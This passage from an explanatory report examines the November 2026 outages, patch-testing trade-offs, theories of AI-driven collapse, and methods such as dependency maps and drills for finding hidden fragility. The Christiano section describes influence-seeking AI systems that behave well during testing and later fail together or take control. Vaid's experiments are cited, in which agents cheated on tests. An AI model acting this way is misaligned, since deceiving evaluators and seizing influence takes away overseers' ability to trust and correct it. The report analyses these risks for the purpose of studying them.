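Microsoft's early explanations were not entirely reliable. During the outage, it said that increased traffic wasn't the cause, but its final report lists increased load among the conditions that triggered the failure. Microsoft also attributed the missing server capacity to an unrelated fault in its preliminary report, but to planned maintenance in the final one. These revisions are a reason to be cautious about the other outages, for which a company's first statement is often the only evidence.

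### The grounded flights

On the evening of 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from departing anywhere in the United States for about four hours. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of September 2001. Airlines eventually cancelled 16,000 flights, according to Gulf News' *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel to a standstill*.

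The trouble began with a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, part of a project to replace old copper lines with optical fibre. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports FAA administrator Bryan Bedford's explanation to Congress on 1 December. Technicians first tried to install the router on 21 October and failed. When they tried again on 13 November, a flaw in the fibre line made the router difficult to configure, but a technician forced the installation through.

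The router then flooded a backup copper line with messages, which spread through the network. Controllers at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights reported unreliable radar and communications, at times on both their main and backup lines. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, instead emphasised that two types of router were incompatible. It has carried out similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic.

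Bedford and L3Harris may disagree about who was at fault, but both describe an equipment upgrade and neither mentions a security patch. Someone apparently went ahead with a change despite a warning sign, which can also happen with a rushed patch. That similarity may help explain why people grouped the two together, but technicians can rush a change whether or not AI has found a flaw.

### The other failures

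Most of the other organisations explained far less. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, collected what each had disclosed by 18 November.

At Workday, which supplies payroll and personnel software, services at a disaster recovery site unexpectedly wrote to the live databases and left the data inconsistent. One headline attributed the resulting outage to the company's own test of its backup system.

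United Airlines lost systems that its pilots use to communicate and to get an aircraft's final weight before departure. The failure lasted about an hour and a half, and the airline did not explain the cause in detail. Apple blamed an "internal update" for failures of iCloud, Apple Pay and other services, but did not say what the update was for.

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, blamed its outage on a software bug in systems on its own premises. The outage delayed payments through Zelle, a service for sending money between banks, so customers of other banks also noticed it. A bad patch can introduce a bug, so the bank's statement doesn't settle whether a patch was involved.

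The NSA's failure fits the theory best. Its classified internal network slowed down, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, traced the trouble to work on the PHP flaws. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that several other sources did the same. DiMolfetta's *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (2026) reports that the network appeared to be working again by 20 November.

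The NSA published an advisory in October recommending the PHP patches. Its own network failed nearly four weeks after those patches came out, so it isn't clear that the agency rushed. It hasn't disclosed whether it installed them after weeks of testing or left them in a queue and then installed them untested.

The table sorts the seven failures by how good the evidence is that a security patch caused them.

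| Failure | Stated cause | Evidence for a security patch |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, 17 November | Patching the PHP flaws | Strong, from the director of national intelligence and other sources |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Software bug | Second-hand, from a senator's office and unnamed sources |
| Apple, 17 November | Internal update | Very weak, since the update's purpose is unknown |
| United, 16 November | None given in detail | None |
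| Workday, 13 November | Recovery site wrote to live databases | None, and the stated cause is different |
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | Defect in a July update | None, and a detailed report gives another cause |
| FAA, 13 November | Router installation on a flawed line | None, and testimony to Congress gives another cause |

### Can the outages be unrelated and still have something in common?

The evidence about the banks is mostly second-hand. Three people familiar with private conversations told *The Washington Sun* that Wall Street executives and the NSA had blamed the outages on rushed fixes for AI-found flaws. Stanciuc repeats the report but notes that The Next Web had not verified it. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA and banking outages.

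Bank executives know more about their systems than outsiders do, but they have a reason to prefer this explanation. A bank that broke its systems while defending its customers against AI looks better than one that failed to test its software. Neither account names the patch or the system it broke.

Clayton told Congress that he had seen no indication that the outages were related. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said they had distinct causes, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). But he also said that companies' patches were sometimes causing short-term disruption.

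These statements can all be true. Clayton and Rubio mainly wanted to rule out a coordinated attack. Suppose 1,000 organisations each have a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in a given week. On average, one will fail that week. If a surge in patching doubles the risk for all of them, the average rises to two, even though they share no supplier and no fault spreads between them. An investigator who examined each failure separately would correctly find a different technical cause every time, but could miss the surge in patching that had made them all more likely.

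If fixes for AI-found flaws did cause the outages, that would be a structural risk rather than a common-cause failure. Showing this would require counting the changes organisations made, and how many went wrong, before and after AI sped up the search for flaws. Nobody has published such a count, and the US Cyber Safety Review Board, which might have investigated, has no members.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) went further in *Trust, but prepare*, calling the disruption the "first true wave of unintended consequences" of powerful AI, though they also listed routine updates to old equipment among its causes. The evidence on the seven failures in the table doesn't support a claim that strong.

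### Could it have been chance?

Mark Giles, research director at Ookla, which runs Downdetector, thinks the timing looks like "a bit of a coincidence". He says in Gioino's *'The whole internet screams at once'* (2026) that Downdetector records a large outage, meaning more than 50,000 American reports about one company in a day, a little more than once a week. The week of the November outages had four, but two other weeks in the preceding year had more, one at Christmas and one in June.

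A rough calculation supports him. If large outages happened independently at an average of 1.1 a week, about 2.6% of weeks would have at least four, or one or two weeks a year. The past year had at least three such weeks, which is slightly high but not remarkable, and two of them came before anyone announced the PHP flaws.

The week looks more unusual by other measures. Americans filed 6.4 million reports in seven days, four times the normal number. Nearly 3.9 million of these were about Microsoft's outage, but without them the total would still have been about 1.6 times that of a typical week. On 17 November, Downdetector flagged problems at 67 US services, the most on any day that year, compared with 16 on a typical day.

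Giles also points out that, excluding the pandemic years, outages in Downdetector's American and British data have become less common since about 2022. This counts against any claim that society's computer systems are steadily getting worse. It is weaker evidence about the effect of patching, because the number of Microsoft's fixes jumped only in mid-2026, and a few bad months would hardly alter a trend over several years. Downdetector's data also don't show what caused an outage, and they are unlikely to include problems on a classified network, where the one well-supported case occurred.

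Academics disagreed about how much anyone knew. Arun Sundararajan of New York University told ABC News that people had become dramatically better at detecting flaws without becoming equally quick at correcting them. His colleague Vasant Dhar was more sceptical of the official account, saying that "no one has fully explained anything" beyond asserting that patches had caused outages. Dhar spoke before Bedford testified, but his complaint still applies to the banks, United and Apple.

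### Patch now or test first?

Even if patches caused several of the outages, installing them may have been the right decision. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compares patching to repairing a cracked bridge. Closing the bridge disrupts traffic, but a collapse would be worse. This is a good argument for patching, but it doesn't show how much testing patches need before they are installed.

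Testing reduces the chance that a patch will break something, but it leaves the flaw open for longer. If an organisation tests for t days, its expected cost is roughly

a × B × t + q(t) × F

where a is the daily chance of a successful attack, B is the cost of a breach, q(t) is the chance that the patch still breaks something after t days of testing, and F is the cost of that failure. Suppose a breach costs 100 and a broken system costs 10. An untested patch breaks something 2% of the time, and each day of testing halves that risk.

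| Days of testing | Expected cost if attacks succeed on 1 day in 10,000 | Expected cost if attacks succeed on 1 day in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 4.01 |

With these invented numbers, the organisation should test a patch for about four days if attacks are rare, but install it immediately if the flaw is under heavy attack. Even one day of testing is worthwhile only if the daily chance of a successful attack is below 1 in 1,000.

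Organizations with the same flaw can therefore have good reason to make different decisions. Anyone on the internet can attack a public website that runs PHP. A classified internal network is normally much harder to reach, so the NSA may have had more reason to test than a newspaper did. But a disloyal employee, or an attacker who has already got in elsewhere, can still threaten an internal network.

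An outage can also make a breach more likely. Microsoft's outage delayed a feature that removes malicious emails after delivery, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). An organisation that counts only lost working hours will therefore underestimate the harm from a bad patch.

The calculation also changes when many organisations face the same decision. If they take turns installing a patch, the later ones can avoid any fault that the first ones discover. But the last ones remain exposed to attack the longest, and each organisation has a reason to let someone else go first.

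### When discovery outpaces testing

Finding flaws faster should eventually make software safer, since attackers can't exploit a fixed flaw. The danger comes while fixes can't be tested as quickly as flaws are found. Jeff Collins, who runs the technology company WanAware, told Forlini that AI finds flaws "at machine speed" while testing and installing fixes still happen at human speed.

Suppose an organisation can test 100 patches a week but receives 150. If it tests every patch before installing it, its backlog grows by 50 a week. After ten weeks, 500 patches are waiting, and a new one waits five weeks to be tested. Installing 50 a week untested would avoid the backlog, but if 2% of those broke something, the organisation would have one failure a week on average.

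So faster discovery can increase the risk of both breaches and outages. In the earlier example, four days of testing was best for a flaw that attackers rarely exploited. But if the patch has to wait in a queue for five weeks before testing can begin, the expected harm from the delay alone is 0.35, compared with 0.20 from installing it untested at once. Skipping the test may then be reasonable for each patch, even though the organisation would be much better off with more capacity to test.

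Defenders could shorten the queue by first patching the flaws that attackers are using. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck told Reuters that people had disclosed about 100,000 flaws in 2026, of which 1,363 were known to have been exploited, or about 1 in 73. If defenders could identify those flaws in advance, they could patch them immediately and take their time over the rest.

Organisations can't reliably tell which flaws are safe to leave unpatched. Some attacks go unnoticed, and some flaws may have gone unexploited only because organisations patched them quickly. A published patch can also show attackers where the flaw was, and AI may make it easier to turn that information into an attack. The share of flaws that attackers exploited in the past is therefore only a rough guide to the risk of leaving one unpatched.

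Steinhauer expects the problem to be temporary because he thinks the number of discoveries will peak and then fall as organisations fix the underlying weaknesses in their software. That is plausible for old programs that nobody changes. But companies keep writing new software, and better models may find flaws that today's models miss, so the peak could be a long way off.

AI could also speed up the testing. Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, warns that a model may find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else the fix will break. A tool that could predict this would help testing keep up with the discovery of flaws, but only if it tested patches under realistic conditions. Microsoft tested its July update on weaker machines, and more days of the same tests would probably not have found the defect.

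## Could accumulated fragility end in a global catastrophe?

The services that failed in November 2026 came back within hours or days. A global catastrophe would be far worse. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) suggests defining one, roughly, as the death of at least 10% of humanity, which today is more than 800 million people. By comparison, the World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or 0.2% of the world's population. No AI failure has come close to either number of deaths, so the case that one could do so rests on argument rather than experience.

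### How useful inventions could add up to a danger

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. A white ball is a technology that benefits humanity, a grey one has mixed effects, and a black one by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity gets much better at governing and policing itself.

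Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that white and grey balls could be enough to cause a catastrophe, because each new technology tends to depend on others. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and after a loss it could often borrow from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellites, chips from distant factories and remote servers, and a failure in any of these can affect the neighbours too. Manheim hypothesises that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

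Even a small yearly risk of collapse makes collapse almost certain if the risk continues indefinitely. If the chance of collapse is p every year, the chance of at least one collapse in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses an invented starting risk of 0.1% a year.

| Annual chance of collapse | Within 100 years | Within 500 years | With no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 9.5% | 39% | 100% |
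| Doubles every century | 9.5% | 96% | 100% |
| Halves every century | 9.5% | 18% | 18% |

A society would be certain to collapse eventually even if its fragility never increased. Growing fragility would make it collapse much sooner, but a society that kept reducing the risk fast enough might never collapse.

### Do Manheim's assumptions fit today's AI?

Manheim names three assumptions and accepts that the hypothesis fails if any of them is false. One is that new technologies will keep favouring efficiency over robustness in at least one critical system, such as farming, communication or transport. Much of today's AI fits this description. Cloudflare's rapid updates, for example, kept its bot filter current but also let one bad file crash websites around the world. Small models that run on a customer's own computer are a counterexample, but the assumption requires only one critical system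 to become more fragile. It is harder to show that one fragile system would bring down the others.

Manheim also assumes that economic growth won't make resources so abundant that robustness becomes cheap. The engineer Eric Drexler has described a future in which resources grow faster than demand, making robustness cheap. AI could help bring this about, for example by freeing radiologists whom a health service could keep in reserve. But organisations under competitive pressure to cut costs will be tempted to employ fewer people instead, and an AI company short of computers has little reason to leave many idle. Manheim's assumption therefore looks plausible for now, though it depends on choices that governments and companies could change.

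The remaining assumption is that fragility stays hard to see, so some failures will be a surprise. AI is making this less true of software by finding flaws that people had missed. If engineers could foresee most failures, they could build a specific backup for each one, which is cheaper than keeping general reserves.

Dependence between organisations is harder to find than a flaw in a program. Manheim describes carmakers that had tried to protect their supply chains but learned after the 2011 tsunami in Japan that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory there. An AI system could search for such connections, but only if companies disclosed them.

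### From a fragile system to collapse

Fragile systems can fail without civilisation collapsing, so Manheim adds further conditions for collapse. People must be unable to return to simpler methods, perhaps because they have scrapped the old equipment or lost the skills to use it. Failures must also spread from one system to another or share a cause.

The least obvious condition is that failures must be rare. People would stop building on a new technology that failed every week, but if it fails once in 20 years, they may build several more layers on top before they discover the fault, and by then they can't easily remove it. Moderate spending on reliability can therefore make the eventual failure worse, because it prevents the small failures that would have revealed the problem.

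Manheim expects companies to spend too little on reliability, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a failure would destroy a company worth 10 and cost everyone else 990. Removing a 1% annual chance of that failure is worth 0.1 a year to the company but 10 a year to society as a whole.

Fragility is not inevitable. Manheim acknowledges that computer networks are robust because engineers designed them to keep working when parts fail. But engineers mostly plan for faults they expect, and their backups are often copies of the original, so the same fault can disable both. In an ecosystem, several different species may do the same job, so a disease that kills one may spare the others.

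Arnscheidt and colleagues reach similar conclusions. They distinguish hazards (shocks such as a war or a pandemic) from vulnerabilities (weaknesses). Some hazards, such as asteroids, come from outside human society, but people create many of the worst ones, including nuclear weapons, climate change and advanced AI. People also create the vulnerabilities, often for the same reasons. A company or state that puts profit or power first may build something dangerous and also cut its reserves.

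They identify three trends that make the world more vulnerable: closer connections, less diversity and greater reliance on advanced technology. To explain the first, they borrow the image of 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if they fall, they all fall at once. People's reactions can then make the damage worse. When food prices jump, for example, governments often restrict exports to protect their own citizens, which usually raises prices further.

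Arnscheidt and colleagues also describe latent risk, which stays dormant until conditions change. For example, if people cooled the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere and then suddenly stopped, the planet would warm very quickly. A hospital that has given up paper triage faces the same kind of risk. The paper is a framework for thinking about such risks, but it doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

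### Kasirzadeh: many small harms and one shock

Many accounts of AI catastrophe involve a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that smaller harms could accumulate instead. The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems cause many separate harms, such as manipulation, security breaches and job losses.
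2. These harms spread through the economy, politics and the military, and make one another worse.
3. Each harm leaves institutions less able to deal with the next.
4. Eventually a modest shock causes a collapse from which civilisation can't recover.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made public debate almost impossible, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out and regional conflicts grow into wars. Recovery fails because every government is struggling with its own crisis and people no longer trust one another enough to cooperate.

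The attack is deliberate, but nobody planned the weaknesses that make it so destructive. A faulty update that caused the same blackouts would have the same effect. The first two premises have real precedents on a smaller scale, but the fourth has none, and the scenario makes it plausible partly by assuming that so much has already gone wrong. The scenario describes one way civilisation could collapse but gives little idea of how likely this is.

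### Christiano: automated systems that fail together

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together. His argument adds a premise about what the systems want:

1. Training may produce some AI systems that seek influence for themselves. They behave well while they are being tested because this is how they gain influence.
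2. Society comes to depend on such systems, and people can't reliably tell them from trustworthy ones.
3. At some point, society could no longer recover if many of them failed together, so they have less reason to keep behaving well.

The trigger could be a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few AI systems fail, which puts others in conditions unlike those they were trained on, and they fail too. Frightened people make mistakes as well. Recovery fails because the influence-seeking systems are still there and are too sophisticated to remove.

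Christiano considers this the key difference from an ordinary accident. Without influence-seeking systems, his scenario is a severe cascade of failures, and the survivors could at least try to rebuild. The evidence for that premise is indirect. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread between AI agents, which suggests that many systems can start misbehaving together when their circumstances change. But those agents were trying to pass a test, not to gain power.

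Carl Shulman, replying to the post, doubts that a world partly out of control would last long. He argues that people would either use the AI systems they could still mostly trust to fix the others or, if they had lost the power to do that, soon lose almost all control. Christiano accepts that the period of gradual decline could be brief, but focuses on it because people could still change the outcome then. If Shulman is right, preventing an AI takeover matters more than reducing fragility.

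### Kulveit and colleagues: a decline without a trigger

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without a sudden shock. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP.

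If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of this leverage. A strike achieves little if machines can replace the strikers, and a government with automated police doesn't have to worry that officers will refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation to that of states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

Recovery would fail because people would have lost the means to correct the problem. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but its citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually be unable to afford land, energy or even food.

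People losing control of the economy and the electricity supply is a different danger from fragility, because the machines could work perfectly throughout. Electricity would stay on and the economy might grow quickly. The two dangers would combine if a shortage struck after people had lost their influence, because they could no longer insist that scarce food or electricity go to them first. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work of reducing such risks would be managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

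### Do small failures prevent large ones?

Past disruptions are somewhat reassuring because engineers restored services after the CrowdStrike update and Microsoft's outage, and most people managed in the meantime with other tools or none. But a short record is weak evidence about rare disasters. Even if the annual risk of catastrophe were 26%, there would be a 5% chance of getting through ten years without one. The real risk is probably far lower, but the record alone isn't enough to show that.

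A better reason for optimism is that people learn from failures. Stock exchanges introduced new trading pauses after the flash crash, and Waymo changed its software after the San Francisco power cut. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) explains why this works better in some fields than in others. When a vehicle crashes, investigators can usually trace the harm to a fault, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. Researchers still disagree, however, about how much harm social media causes. By the same reasoning, companies are likely to learn quickly from outages but slowly from lost skills or from an error shared by every hospital's software.

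Christiano worries that people could be too good at fixing small failures. If they stop every problem early, they may never get the medium-sized warning that would persuade them to make deeper changes. This is possible, but the argument needs to be used carefully, because both frequent failures and a lack of failures can count as evidence of danger under it. The changes organisations make after a failure are more informative. For example, an airline that corrects a faulty update removes only that fault, but it becomes less fragile if it also arranges to keep flying without the supplier.

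### Would people react in time?

A slow decline gives people time to resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including only the feedback that makes matters worse. People have organised against technologies that threatened them. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI.

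The outcome depends on whether weaknesses grow faster than people repair them. Suppose weaknesses grow by 10% a year. Over a decade, the total rises by about 63% if institutions repair 5% a year, and falls by about 18% if they repair 12%. Small differences between the rates of growth and repair can therefore determine whether a society becomes more or less fragile, but neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues estimate these rates.

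Jedlička also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds because their laws and institutions differ. This would make a simultaneous global collapse less likely, since countries that depended less on AI could help the others. The protection would be weaker if those countries still relied on the same few suppliers.

But resistance doesn't always make a society more stable. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause a sudden social upheaval, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. Resistance can also fail, as the machine-breakers showed by having little lasting effect. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies will use their growing wealth to influence politics, and that countries that hold back will fall behind their rivals. Jedlička's criticism is therefore a good reason to doubt that decline is inevitable, but not to rule it out.

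### Collapse is not extinction

Humanity has survived the collapse of many civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more closely connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 spread and disrupted trade. The pandemic shows that a local problem can become global within weeks. But societies kept functioning, and scientists developed vaccines within a year, so the pandemic is poor evidence that global damage would be permanent.

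Arnscheidt and colleagues give stronger reasons to doubt that civilisation would recover from a complete collapse. Earlier generations have burned most of the coal and oil that was easy to reach, so survivors might be unable to industrialise again. Small, scattered populations could also die out one by one. But survivors could take metal from ruined cities instead of mining it. Arnscheidt and colleagues stress that all this reasoning is speculative.

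A catastrophe could be immense without being permanent. If modern farming and transport stopped for long enough, hundreds of millions of people could starve, even if later generations rebuilt everything.

### The case that AI makes societies sturdier

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may cause serious harm through inequality, lost trust and concentrated power, but they think such risks are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They expect organisations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has performed well on less important ones. They also think governments have good reason to regulate AI, because accidents mainly harm the country where they happen.

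These expectations are sensible for faults that testing can reveal, but less reassuring for faults that appear only when several conditions coincide, such as the one in Microsoft's July update, or for suppliers whose failures cross borders. *AI is not normal technology* argues that events have already disproved some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions, or soon will, including those about forecasting and persuasion. If AI improves faster than they expected, societies will have less time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject numerical estimates of AI catastrophe because no similar past events exist to base them on, but that lack of precedent also makes their own judgment of "unlikely" uncertain.

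They mainly recommend resilience, which would be useful whether or not they are right about the risks. They favour early-warning systems, better incident reporting and using AI for defence. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as potential catastrophes. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies, partly because many services would then share the same flaws, but they concede that wide availability could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

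AI can also strengthen societies directly. Rémi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that their weather model, GraphCast, was more accurate than the best conventional system of its kind on 90% of 1,380 measures. In 2024, Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google found that an AI system could predict extreme floods on rivers without gauges five days ahead about as reliably as a leading global system could identify them on the day. Five extra days give people time to move to safety or reinforce a dam, so the same flood can do much less harm.

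AI also helps engineers find and fix software flaws. But the number of fixes doesn't measure how much harm they prevented, and a fix can itself cause an outage.

The effect of such tools on fragility depends partly on whether people keep using the older ones. GraphCast, an AI weather model, learned from records that a conventional model helped produce. AI gives weather services a second source of forecasts that may make different mistakes, as long as they keep their conventional models running. If they all switch to one AI model and shut down the rest, forecasts may be better on most days, but every country could miss the same storm.

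### From a bad day to a global collapse

Serious local and national disruptions are well documented, such as the CrowdStrike outage and the grounding of US flights, though neither began with an AI system. The clearest cases involving AI include Waymo's stalled taxis and the Cloudflare outage, both of which were over by the next day.

To kill hundreds of millions of people, a failure would have to cut off food, water or power in many countries at once and last longer than their reserves. Repairs and manual fallbacks would also have to fail, and the countries still functioning would have to be unable to help enough. If each of these four conditions had a 10% chance of being met once the earlier ones were, a failure that could start this sequence would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting all four. At 50% each, the chance would be 1 in 16.

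Nobody knows the real probabilities of these steps, and they probably depend on one another. For example, if every country has lost the skill to run its power grid by hand, blackouts will last longer and fewer countries will be able to help. The outages so far are evidence mainly about the first step, because none of them lasted long enough to use up a country's food or fuel.

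## How can hidden fragility be found before it causes harm?

Weaknesses in a country's fallbacks usually exist for years before an outage exposes them, so there is time to find them first. A hospital can count the nurses who can triage by hand, for example, and a bank can list its suppliers. But the figures that organisations normally collect leave out most of the information needed to do this.

### Why good figures can hide a weakness

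Ordinary performance figures can improve while fragility grows, as they did when the three hospitals switched to a shared triage tool. Each hospital also keeps its own log, which doesn't show that the tool failed at the others on the same days. Anyone who compared the logs would notice this at once, because three independent tools that each fail on 1% of days would all fail on the same day only once in a million days. The supplier could easily make the comparison but has little reason to publish the result.

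This comparison works only if the tool has already failed a few times. If a shared provider had a 5% chance each year of an outage longer than a day, an observer would have to wait 59 years for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. By then, most of the record would come from systems that are no longer used.

### Why testing one model at a time is not enough

A test of a single model measures how often it is wrong, but not whether other models are wrong about the same cases. A regulator could test every product on the market this way and still not know how often a second model would catch the patients the first one missed.

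Testing systems separately also misses behaviour that appears only when they interact. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing another agent's cheat accepted.

### Tracing shared suppliers

A dependency map traces each essential service to the companies it relies on, and then to the companies those rely on. It shows how many services would stop if one supplier did. The deeper levels matter most because they can reveal shared suppliers. For example, if competing triage products use the same model in the same data centre, only their vendors' lists of suppliers would show it.

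European financial supervisors collected registers of technology contracts from banks, insurers and other firms, and in November 2025 they named 19 providers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

The quality of such a map is limited by what suppliers disclose. After the chatbot outages of September 2026, SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" without naming them. The map can also go out of date quickly, since an AI company can move work between data centres without telling its customers. And it doesn't show how much harm a failure would do, because one customer may have a good fallback and another none.

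### Counting the errors that models share

Researchers can test several models on the same cases, which have known answers, and count how often the models get the same cases wrong. Kim and colleagues did this with hundreds of language models and found far more shared errors than chance would produce.

Before buying a second triage tool as a check on its first, a hospital could use old records to see whether the two miss the same patients. Suppose each tool missed 200 of 2,000 seriously ill patients. If their errors were independent, both tools would have missed about 20 of the same patients, so the second would catch about 180 of the first tool's 200 errors. If they missed 120 of the same patients, the second would catch only 80.

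The hospital should then look at how experienced nurses ranked those 120 patients. If the nurses ranked most of them correctly, a human check would help more than a second model. If the nurses missed them too, the cases are probably hard for anyone, and the hospital may need a better medical test.

Tests on old records can't cover a disease that nobody has seen yet, and their results apply only to the versions tested. They also don't measure the risk of outages, because two models with completely different errors may still run in the same building, where one outage could stop both.

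### Assuming that something has failed

In a stress test, people assume a failure and work out what would follow. They don't need to estimate how likely the failure is, which is especially useful when there are so few past cases. The cause of the failure also matters little. Starks (2026), in *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*, reports a similar point from Nick Andersen, acting director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA. After the outages of November 2026, Andersen said that alarm about AI-found flaws might have overshadowed the need to withstand all kinds of technical trouble.

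In 2024 the European Central Bank required 109 banks to explain how they would recover from a hypothetical cyberattack that had damaged their main databases, and 28 of them had to carry out a recovery test. But a bank's recovery plan can look sound on its own and still fail when other banks have an outage at the same time. A joint test would assume that one cloud provider was down for all the banks, and check whether they were counting on the same spare computers and emergency contractors.

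Testing what happens if a common model is wrong is harder, because everything appears to be working. Airports use software that adds pictures of fictitious weapons to X-ray images of luggage and records whether security staff notice. A hospital could similarly add invented patients with wrong rankings and count how many the nurses correct, which would measure overreliance directly. However, this could only test errors that somebody had thought of, and staff who knew about the test might be more alert than usual.

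### Timing a service without the system

Drills that switch a system off show what people can do without it, whereas a stress test on paper may show only what they expect to do. In 2011, Netflix described a program called Chaos Monkey that turns off the company's own servers at random during working hours to check whether other machines take over. In a hospital, people usually take over instead, so a drill there has to measure how long they take.

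Suppose an emergency department receives 12 patients an hour. Its one triage nurse can assess 20 an hour with the tool but 10 by hand. Before the drill, managers decide that the department passes only if no patient waits more than 15 minutes for triage during a 24-hour outage, about as long as Microsoft's in November. Without the tool, the queue grows by two patients an hour, and each patient in it adds six minutes to the wait.

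| Time since switch-off | Average number waiting | Wait for a new arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1 | 6 minutes |
| 75 minutes | 2.5 | 15 minutes |
| 4 hours | 8 | 48 minutes |
| 24 hours | 48 | 4 hours 48 minutes |

With one nurse, the department reaches its limit after 75 minutes. If a second nurse starts after an hour, the two can clear the queue in 15 minutes and then keep up. Managers can now replace the vague aim of coping without the tool with a requirement they can check, that a second triage nurse be at work within 75 minutes, even at three in the morning. Patients don't arrive at a steady rate, so a sensible department would aim for a shorter time.

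The nurses also have to be accurate. If a drill includes 20 seriously ill patients and the nurses identify all of them, their usual miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%, because nurses with that rate would have a 5% chance of a perfect result. Five perfect drills of the same size would lower this upper limit to about 3%. To protect patients during a drill, the tool could keep running where the triage nurse can't see it, with a colleague ready to step in if it flags someone the nurse has ranked too low.

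Three hospitals could each pass this drill separately but still be short of staff if all three lost their tools at once. If each plans to call a second nurse from the same agency, and the agency has only two free, one hospital will get nobody. The organisers can check for this without switching off the tools, by phoning the agency on behalf of all three hospitals on the same morning and counting the nurses it offers.

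Drills can miss weaknesses in other ways. Managers who know the date may put their best staff on duty, and a drill that lasts an afternoon doesn't show how people cope when they are exhausted. A real outage may also take down the phones that staff would use to call for help.

### Learning from near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but didn't. For example, the shared tool might fail for ten minutes at 4 am, when no patients are waiting. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so they provide evidence sooner.

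Since 1976, NASA has collected more than two million confidential reports of near misses and other safety problems from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. Independent Australia's *AI near misses* argues for similar openness about AI, with enough detail to show what went wrong, who noticed, who acted and whether the fix worked. To reveal a shared dependence, reports would also need to include the supplier, the model version and the exact time. Otherwise, nobody could tell that three hospitals had reported the same fault.

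Staff can't report errors they don't notice, so error reporting is weakest where they have lost the skill to recognise them. The number of reports is also hard to interpret, because it may rise when systems get worse or when staff become more willing to speak up.

### What incident databases count

Two large public databases record events involving AI. The AI Incident Database covers alleged harms and near harms. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that covers events in which AI led to harm and separately lists "hazards", which could plausibly have led to harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found 1,460 incidents in the first database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the second.

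The difference in size comes partly from how each database works. Human editors sort submissions to the AI Incident Database, and 123 named contributors made 84% of those submissions. The OECD monitor uses language models to sort news coverage and groups articles within a four-day window, so a later article about an old event may count as a new incident.

Both databases depend heavily on the news. Mengesha and colleagues list six steps between a harm and its entry in a database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise AI as a cause, a record must survive, the record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. Losses compound across the steps. If 90% of cases got through each step, the database would capture 53% of them, but if half did, it would capture 1.6%. A fatal crash involving a driverless car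 has a good chance of getting through, but a credit model that penalises people in certain postcodes may be used for years and then replaced without anyone noticing the pattern.

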